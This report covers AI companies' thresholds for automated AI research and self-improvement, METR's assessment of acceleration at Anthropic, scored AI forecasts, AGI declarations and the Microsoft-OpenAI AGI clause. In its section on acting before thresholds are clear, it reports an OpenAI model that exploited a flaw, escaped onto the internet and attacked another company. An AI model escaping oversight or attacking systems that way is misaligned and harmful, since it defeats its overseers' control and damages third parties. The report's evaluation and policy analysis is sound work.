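The companies' thresholds for AI research look more measurable than their biology thresholds, because the speed of progress can be measured. The companies fear that AI could improve itself so quickly that every other danger arrives before anyone has prepared for it. OpenAI's High level is AI that helps researchers, compared with 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI's automated research intern, which does well-defined tasks under direction, sounds close to that description.

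OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement is either a "superhuman research-scientist" agent or a pace, sustained for several months, at which OpenAI makes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique on an AI forum, objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for calling a research agent superhuman, when AI is already superhuman at many narrow tasks. It adds that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5's biology and hacking skills, but nobody outside OpenAI tested its ability to improve AI.

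Google DeepMind has one threshold for AI that has sped up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate, and another for AI that could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. A model meets Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably involve the automation of research. If progress tripled in speed, it would pass Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's, but fall well short of the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical level.

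Anthropic has worked hardest on its wording, and its revisions show why defining a threshold is difficult. In February 2026 the threshold was AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, so in April Anthropic specified the rate of progress. In July it considered a case in which progress from human effort slows and AI makes up exactly the difference, so that progress continues at its old speed but would be far slower without AI. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and it conceded that this idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

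Under the July wording, progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Automation must also plausibly be responsible for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. This outlines an operational definition, but Anthropic doesn't say which index measures progress, and words such as "plausible" and "substantially" leave it considerable room for judgement.

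### Asking the staff

Until early 2026, companies could show that a model had not reached the AI research threshold by showing that it failed at research tasks, but then models began to pass them. In February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold the company used at the time, but said that confidently ruling this out had become harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like".

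METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined a decision that Anthropic had based largely on a survey of 16 staff. Even if all 16 had been chosen at random and had given the same answer, as many as one in six of their colleagues might have disagreed. When METR (2026) reviewed the original report, it also objected to the framing of the questions and the coarse choice of answers, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's view that the risk was very low. METR still agreed with that view, based on its own tests and the absence of any sign that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field.

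People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. AI has improved greatly since, but the bias may remain. An online discussion started by wunan cites a survey in which heavy users at Anthropic reported a median speed-up of twofold and a mean of more than threefold. The gap suggests that a few enthusiasts gave very high numbers.

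Anthropic employees surveyed about Claude Mythos Preview reported that it made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all its AI assistance if its technical staff could instead fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into every hour. The author thought it very unlikely that AI was worth that much. Finishing a program four times as fast doesn't speed up the rest of an employee's work, and a survey that asks only about "productivity" doesn't show which kind of speedup employees had in mind.

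By October, staff answers averaged about 12 for the most capable internal model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that staff voted with emoji in informal polls on the workplace messaging service Slack, and that METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's autumn assessment is the most thorough outside attempt to answer the question. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR internal benchmark scores, figures on training compute and headcount, and about 15 interviews with staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It took no payment, but Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*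 that AI companies give METR access to their models and free use of them.

Its estimate that progress roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, covers well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the comparison. Most of the team agreed with it. The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, this figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Gregory Lewis's warning about the Epoch index also applies here, because any claim about how fast the index rises depends on how its scale is spaced.

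METR also tried including models from every developer, and the figure fell to 1.4. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The newer, unreleased models are evidence of a real change in pace because they continued the steeper trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump when Mythos appeared and no other change in pace.

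METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It was much less sure that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of it, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

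Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR, the company said the details could help other developers speed up. That reason is believable, and METR could at least describe where the redactions affected its conclusions. But METR thought readers had to rely on its judgment much more than they should.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

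People reach different answers from much the same facts. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic's public position in August was that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its best tests had stopped registering improvements.

METR also saw the private version of that report, in which the central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic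 risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report and the policy's wording that Anthropic had already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

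Cotra's reading is reasonable, but METR's figure and Anthropic's threshold use different baselines. METR compared the past year with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest extended rate before AI contributed much. METR noted that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. If Anthropic's fastest earlier period was 20 per cent above the average, 1.9 times the average is only about 1.6 times the fastest rate. But AI was already helping with some research during the comparison period, so progress without AI would have been slower and the true ratio higher. We can't tell from the published figures which correction is larger.

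Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, make the final decision on its risk assessments. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". The people who decide whether the precise threshold of a doubling has been met can therefore estimate the speed-up only roughly.

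If Anthropic concludes that a model crosses the line, its promise to delay development when it has a clear lead begins to apply. If the public risk report also leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk, at least one external reviewer must examine the full report and publish an opinion.

### Google's answer, and the choice of measure

By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Google credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment in its organisation. However, in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's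 chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

Both statements can be true. A steady index means that progress has not accelerated, but AI may still be supplying a growing share of it as other sources decline. Anthropic excluded this case from its threshold in July. By that standard, Google's steady index is good evidence that runaway self-improvement had not begun there, but it is weak evidence about how much slower Google would be without AI.

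The two companies may really differ, since Anthropic might use AI more effectively in research or have more work that AI can do. But measurements within Anthropic alone range from 1.9 to 52.

| Measure | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of training code on an internal test | 52 times the original by April 2026, up from about 3 times in May 2025 | Skill at one well-defined task |
| Staff's estimates of their own speed-up | About 12 times | How much faster people feel |
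| Code merged per engineer | 8 times the 2021–2025 level | Quantity of code |
| Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | Rising 1.9 times as fast | Progress on benchmarks |
| The same kind of index with all developers' models | Rising 1.4 times as fast | Progress on benchmarks, with a different comparison |
| Google's internal capability index | Steady rate | Progress on Google's chosen tests |

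Tom's Hardware reports a test in which each new model has to make the same training code run faster. Training code is only part of research, and a company that trains a model more cheaply may still not know what to train. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls eightfold growth in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In METR's *Notes*, the researcher Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code still implies that researchers are more than twice as productive.

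A large gain for researchers can coexist with a modest one for overall progress. In Anthropic's own example, a company triples its training compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient in a year, which raises its "effective" compute ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold rise (9 × 9). If compute still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of the old algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

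Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling that speed therefore takes nine times as much labour. She puts the necessary increase in labour at roughly 4 to 9 times at the start of an acceleration, but thinks it may be about 10 times by now, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

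The model can also convert a gain in staff productivity into a speed-up in overall progress, which is much smaller. If staff are really 4 times as productive, algorithms improve √4 = 2 times as fast. Compute grows at its old rate, so overall progress is (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5 times as fast, which is still some way below Anthropic's threshold. If staff are 12 times as productive, algorithms improve about 3.5 times as fast and overall progress is about 2.2 times as fast, which is above the threshold.

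The October poll is therefore consistent with METR's finding, as Cotra noticed, but this assumes that labour and compute matter equally. If labour mattered less, with an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5, a twelvefold gain would speed up overall progress only about 1.6 times. Either the emoji poll or the assumed exponent could be wrong by enough to change the answer.

These calculations also explain why Anthropic was right in April to specify the rate of progress. It would have reached a threshold of doubled researcher productivity much earlier, and reaching it would have meant much less. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that an index of benchmark scores favours tasks with clear answers. An AI company could get twice as fast at raising its scores without getting twice as fast at producing systems that do messy work well.

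### Acting before the answer is clear

Companies can reasonably defend relying on judgment for their thresholds, because dangerous skills change faster than tests, some tests would be too dangerous to run, and a fixed number can be too high or too low. If a company applies the safeguards as soon as it can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it doesn't need to know exactly when the model crossed it.

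In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its stronger biology protections for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had reached the threshold. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which tested models from about the same time, suggests that the protections may have come early, which is appropriate for a precaution. Anthropic took a similar approach to the AI research threshold with Opus 4.6. It judged that the model was below the threshold, but because that judgment was subjective, it published the kind of sabotage risk report that crossing the threshold would have required.

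OpenAI has done the same for hacking. Its researchers had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level, but in 2026, after new test results and advice from experts, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. Announcing this uncertainty is more useful than saying nothing until the company is certain.

An incident that summer showed that the wording can be read in different ways. An OpenAI model had exploited an unknown flaw in the company's code, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain "how this threshold works". Another expert thought that the model might have to find a more serious kind of flaw to qualify, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI's definition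 refers to flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" well-protected systems, so a single attack can be alarming without meeting it.

Acting before a threshold has clearly been crossed works best when the safeguard imposes little burden. A company can filter questions about dangerous biology at modest expense, and it can write a report on sabotage whether or not a model strictly needs one. But if it pauses development of its best model, it could lose its lead over competitors. As tests saturate, a company will also be unable to rule out one threshold after another, so a strict rule to act on every doubt would soon make safeguards, or a pause, permanent. Permanent filters are acceptable, but a company will want much stronger evidence before it pauses, and the vague wording of the thresholds will then matter again.

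A company has most reason to change a threshold's wording when a model is close to crossing it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects a leading company to modify a threshold or find a way round it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects companies to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would still like them to honour a threshold even when they think it shouldn't count. Anthropic's July revision closed a real gap in its definition, and the company published its reasons. But the revision also narrowed the cases that count, and METR later found that a crossing was plausible as of mid-July, less than two weeks after the change.

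A company can settle some questions in advance, even if judgment about what is dangerous may be unavoidable. Anthropic could name the index, the comparison period and the method of calculation for its doubling before it sees the next set of results, and still let its staff argue that the number is misleading. It could also let someone else decide, and Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. METR's eleven weeks came closest to that, but METR could only publish an opinion, and Anthropic chose which evidence the public could see.

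## Which predictions could be checked, and how did they turn out?

Elon Musk predicted that in 2025 AI would "probably be smarter than any single human". *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of dated forecasts, rated this mostly false but added that AI's uneven abilities made it difficult to evaluate. Aidan McLau's forecast was easier to check. He gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, meaning one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. No o-series model did, so the review rated the forecast false.

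A forecast can be easy to check but provide little evidence about AGI. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, and defined AGI as a program that proves theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks every step) as competently as he does. The review also marked this forecast false. Even if Taelin had won, few people would have called the result AGI, because a program could meet his definition without being able to write a letter.

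### Forecasts about mathematics

Some of the clearest results come from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school pupils. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of a gold medal by 2025, and experts gave it about 9 per cent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, though all of them failed the sixth and hardest problem. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra gave an 80 per cent chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at that year's contest. Several systems got full marks that July, as she reported in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

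AI also beat expectations on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, where the best score rose from about 5 per cent at the tier's launch in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026. In her January forecasts for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expected the Epoch Capabilities Index to reach 169 by the end of 2026, which corresponds to about 85 per cent on FrontierMath's three easier tiers. She said her Tier 4 forecast was whatever the index implied, which should be below 85 per cent because Tier 4 is harder. AI passed 85 per cent on Tier 4 nearly four months before the end of the year.

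In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter at 30 per cent or less. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof of one of the seven problems, the Riemann hypothesis. He had found it with Claude, guiding the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end.

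Claude's contribution to the proof clearly counts as substantial assistance. Whether Claude itself solved the problem is more debatable, because Alpöge chose much of the direction, but the question doesn't require that. The Riemann hypothesis may not have been the first problem to qualify. AGI Society describes a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, that OpenAI disclosed in September. An internal model generated that proof, and GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified it. A question about winning the prize would still be open, because the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before it pays.

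A common way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 81 per cent scores (1 − 0.81)² = 0.04, and one of 30 per cent scores (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49. The optimists scored much better, but even they probably did not expect it so soon. If the chance is the same every year, 81 per cent over fifteen years implies only about 15 per cent in the first year and a half, and 30 per cent implies less than 4 per cent.

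McLau's forecast perhaps deserves a better mark than it gets. He named the wrong models and was about nine months too early, while many of the panel's experts thought what he predicted might well not happen by 2040. Judging forecasts by a deadline gives a clear result, but it counts a nine-month miss the same as a fifty-year miss.

### Cotra's ten tasks for 2026

Cotra also made forecasts outside mathematics. In January she chose an easier and a harder task in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80 per cent chance of being able to do each easier task by the end of 2026, and about a 20 per cent chance for each harder one. She scored the forecasts in August, and two AI models did much of the checking.

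| Field | Easier task (80%) | State in August | Harder task (20%) | State in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Organising | Plan a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story from one paragraph | Very close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
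| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest Olympiad problem of 2026 | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

Her probabilities imply that AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of the year. By August it had completed two or three of the easier tasks and arguably one of the harder ones, which is consistent with her forecasts. She judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had expected.

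Cotra's forecast about a journal paper was fairly precise, but people still disagreed about whether AI had beaten it. By August, AI had proved or disproved more than a dozen open questions, with proof checkers confirming the results, and Cotra first thought her forecast had clearly been beaten. Others objected that AI could not explain its research well enough to write the paper. Cotra called the forecast "beaten in spirit" because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics when she made it, but someone who had bet on its exact wording could reasonably have refused to pay.

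Whether AI could plan a party is unclear for a different reason. AI seemed able to handle every component, but Cotra couldn't find a case in which it had planned a whole party. One of her AI assistants thought this had probably happened without anyone documenting it. She took the absence of a wedding planned entirely by AI as good evidence that AI couldn't yet do it, because such a wedding would have attracted attention and there is an obvious commercial reason to offer one.

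She also forecast that the longest 50 per cent time horizon METR reported by the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. By early March she thought this was clearly too conservative. METR's figure in November was up to 27 hours, close to her original forecast, although METR had by then switched to new, harder tasks.

Her forecasts for 2025 were wrong in both directions. She overestimated AI's progress on almost every benchmark she forecast. The exception was FrontierMath's original problems, where the top score jumped from about 2 to 24 per cent a week after she registered her prediction. She underestimated the yearly revenue of leading AI companies, calculated as December's sales times twelve. She predicted it would grow from $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. Part of the error may come from the starting figure, which one of her friends put at $6.4 billion. The same rate of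 growth from there would have given about $24 billion.

### Two company deadlines

Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view. Anthropic was the only AI company the author knew of with an official AGI timeline. The author tried to make the prediction more measurable and was sceptical that it would come true.

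By early December 2026 the prediction had neither failed nor clearly come true. If "early 2027" ends in March, a little under four months remain. The prediction requires AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The Riemann hypothesis result is strong evidence for mathematics, but the evidence for biology is less favourable. In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 could not yet replace a world-leading specialist in developing novel weapons. A Nobel Prize winner might also lack the practical skills for that work, so this doesn't rule out Nobel-level ability in biology, but it gives little reason to think the model has it.

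Anthropic's warning about self-improvement is also hard to check. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a news page that links reports to dated predictions, lists a November article in which the company said it was "very close" to AI that can build better versions of itself. Such a system would be an important step towards powerful AI, but "very close" doesn't give a date.

OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026, and announced that month that it had succeeded by its own measurements. It published its definition of the intern in the same post, so nobody outside the company could have applied the definition before the announcement.

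The claim is believable by that definition, which allows human direction. It is less certain by an employer's ordinary understanding of an intern, because OpenAI's agents complete fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. If OpenAI had published a list of tasks and a required success rate in October 2025, everyone could have agreed on whether it had met the goal. Instead, the claim depends on the definition OpenAI chose and on its own data about its product.

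### The record of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might progress from unreliable agents to misaligned superintelligence by the end of 2027. It is a scenario rather than a single forecast, but it contains many dated details that can be checked.

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. It found that the quantities it could measure had advanced at very roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the 32 months between publication and the end of 2027 would become about 49, which would move superintelligence to the middle of 2029.

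That calculation assumes a constant pace, but the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development, so slow progress in the first nine months wouldn't necessarily continue. By November 2026 the group again expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed down. The new forecast is close to the original scenario, but it is another prediction, so it isn't evidence that the scenario was right.

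The scenario's writers graded their own predictions, though they gave themselves a fairly unflattering result. The scenario predicted somewhat faster progress in 2025 than occurred. It is too early to check its most important predictions, that AI will take over AI research and that superintelligence will follow.

### September 2026 and "the AGI era"

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age. He thought that people looking back in a couple of years would say AGI was created at about this time, and that "it might be about this model". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", Axios reported.

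Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that Brockman was making a historical claim, like saying that the first smartphone began the smartphone era even though it lacked most of what phones do today. Such a claim is harder to test than one about what a system can do, because if Astra proved disappointing, later historians could date the era from the next model instead.

Brockman allowed for this himself before the release, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and said OpenAI had originally expected a moment everyone would recognise. He thought Astra, its predecessor or its successor would "cross most people's AGI threshold". This is the most testable version of his claim, because a pollster could ask people what their threshold was and then whether a system had met it.

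Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called the Texas data centre where OpenAI trained Astra "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built the data centre and Nvidia supplied the chips. Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. These interests are a reason to want a test of the claim, though they don't make it false.

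When Huang declared AGI in March, he defined it as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counted his September post as his third declaration of AGI. The post didn't mention the March standard. Gil Luria, a financial analyst, told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build such a company, but that this would remain hypothetical until one existed.

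Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also said that it was "sort of" here, or at least close. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Walsh's prediction is easier to check than either announcement because one agreed example would confirm it.

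### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

Neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition or test, so the AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, compared Astra with tests others had proposed. These include the Turing test and the employment test, in which a machine must do jobs that people are paid to do. The evidence for the Turing test, and for a test of whether a machine can create something its designers can't explain, comes from earlier GPT models. Nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities.

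The available results varied widely. Astra scored 72.6 per cent on a test of computer use, 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam and 57.9 per cent on a test of command-line work, but almost 100 per cent on FrontierMath's hardest tier and on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's preferred harness. The society warned against crediting Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, which came from a stronger internal model.

The consultancy Forrester had described four stages of AGI and expected the first between 2026 and 2030. In September 2026 it announced that Astra had reached this stage, using a definition it had published thirteen months earlier. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* required software to learn new skills, collaborate and build its own tools.

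Publishing the criteria in advance made the claim easier to examine, but the claim doesn't hold up very well. Forrester found that Astra was only just over the threshold on two of the three criteria and called collaboration "the thin leg". Forrester's first stage also allows a system that works within one domain under close supervision, which many people would not call general. Forrester described the arrival as "a year earlier than anybody thought remotely possible", although its own forecast had included 2026.

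Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested to Roytburg that people look for signs of AGI in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. If investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, these rates should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. They had risen three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra added little. Halperin also cited the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell slightly around major model releases. His measure is public and hard for an AI company to manipulate, but it reflects what investors expect, and they could fail to notice AGI.

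### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and called the announcement an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus pointed instead to ten tasks that he had agreed with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on 30 December 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, the two bet on whether AI could do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

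They expected ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks:

- follow a film it has never seen, know when to laugh and explain the plot;
- answer questions about a new novel, including what the text only implies;
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts;
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.

Two tasks require expert skill: writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and reliably producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The other four are at the limit of human ability: writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays, making Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries, and converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form a computer can check.

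The bet specifies most of what a usable threshold needs: a list of tasks, comparison groups, a deadline and a panel of judges whom both men must accept. Each task is allowed about $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work, and using ten entirely separate systems doesn't count. The judges can count a task as feasible even if nobody has attempted it, which avoids the problem of the old Atari game in the Metaculus question. The bet mostly omits success rates, although a later clarification requires AI to convert the proofs in 20 out of 20 papers.

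Both men agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI was general. Forrester objects that several tasks describe superintelligence rather than AGI, and the objection is reasonable, because hardly anyone could win both a Pulitzer Prize and an Oscar. Brundage can't win on the easier tasks alone, because the six adult and expert tasks and the proof conversion make only seven. AI must also write a prize-worthy book or screenplay, or make a Nobel-level discovery.

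In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning. Yet the site's users gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would be able to convert proofs before 2030. Brundage put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, which would normally make sense only if he were at least 91 per cent sure of winning. However, each man has promised to donate his own stake either way, so the result only determines who chooses the charities.

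Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* marked this correct, judging that AI could perhaps pass the reading task but could not do any four. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem reproduces Marcus's first reaction to Astra, which Marcus described as very tentative. He called the model impressive but said that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks.

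The evidence for some tasks has since become stronger. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long and written in a language that a computer can check, and Astra had already formalised the Navier–Stokes proof. That makes converting proofs look feasible, though the agreed test on 20 papers is different from formalising one enormous proof. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to learning new games, but those games are much simpler than most commercial ones. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours.

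The scientific task is the hardest to judge. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is surely as great an achievement as many Nobel Prizes. But the bet requires a paradigm-shifting discovery with little or no human involvement. Alpöge helped direct the proof, and mathematicians had been trying to settle the conjecture for more than 160 years. Marcus and Brundage could each make a good case to the judges. The prose tasks look harder for AI, since Cotra described AI agents' writing as poor in August.

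### Which forecasts people can check

Vague predictions have been harder to refute, but that doesn't make them more accurate. Huang could declare AGI three times because his statements didn't commit him to a result, and when he dropped his one definite test, nobody could say he had failed it. Precise forecasters were often wrong, but their errors were informative. The low odds on an Olympiad gold medal showed that many people had underestimated AI in mathematics, and Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 showed that someone who expects rapid progress can still overestimate it.

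Too few AI forecasts have resolved so far to show who forecasts well, and Sarma and colleagues list this among the field's main weaknesses. Suppose two people each choose five tasks and give each task an 80 per cent chance of being completed within a year. The right figure is 80 per cent for the first person's tasks but only 60 per cent for the second's. The first person has a 74 per cent chance of seeing at least four tasks completed, and the second has a 34 per cent chance. One good year could easily be luck, particularly if the tasks all depend on the same advance in AI.

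The checkable forecasts may also give too favourable a picture of AI. Cotra chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and she warns that this makes them disproportionately easy for AI. Pachocki thinks training improves easily measured abilities fastest, which would explain why. Marcus likewise expected Astra to do best where answers can be verified. Cotra's results fit this pattern, since AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics but only roughly on track in organising events. However, they are weak evidence because they cover only five fields and she did the scoring herself.

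The rapid growth in revenue is some evidence that AI has improved at more than tests, because customers pay for work that no benchmark covers. But revenue also depends on prices, marketing and how many people have heard of a product, so it can't show which abilities have improved.

Forecasters can reduce this bias by choosing tasks, such as Cotra's wedding, that are easy to judge once but difficult to practise millions of times. The couple would know whether the venue was suitable, the guests had seats and the bill stayed within the budget. A developer couldn't hold thousands of real weddings to train the system, so success would be better evidence of AI's general ability than another perfect score in mathematics.

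## What happens when a contract or a law depends on such a threshold?

People argue about who was right when a forecast depends on a vague threshold, but when a contract or a law depends on one, a company can lose billions of dollars or an engineer can go to prison. For almost seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The two companies revised that arrangement several times and finally replaced it with calendar dates. Lawmakers can't easily use dates instead, because the dangers they want to limit depend on what AI can do.

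### The AGI clause

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording from July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI. OpenAI needed money for computing power and agreed to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" in return. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. This fitted OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, since no single investor would have a claim on a system that could do most of the world's paid work.

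OpenAI and Microsoft had not published a way to tell when AGI had arrived. The only public definition, in OpenAI's charter, does not specify what success rate is required, at what cost, or who judges, and OpenAI's own board was to decide. A board that wanted to be free of Microsoft could have declared AGI early, and Microsoft could have objected only by arguing about what the charter means by "most economically valuable work".

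In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a financial threshold for AGI, according to documents that the news site The Information described in December 2024. They would treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

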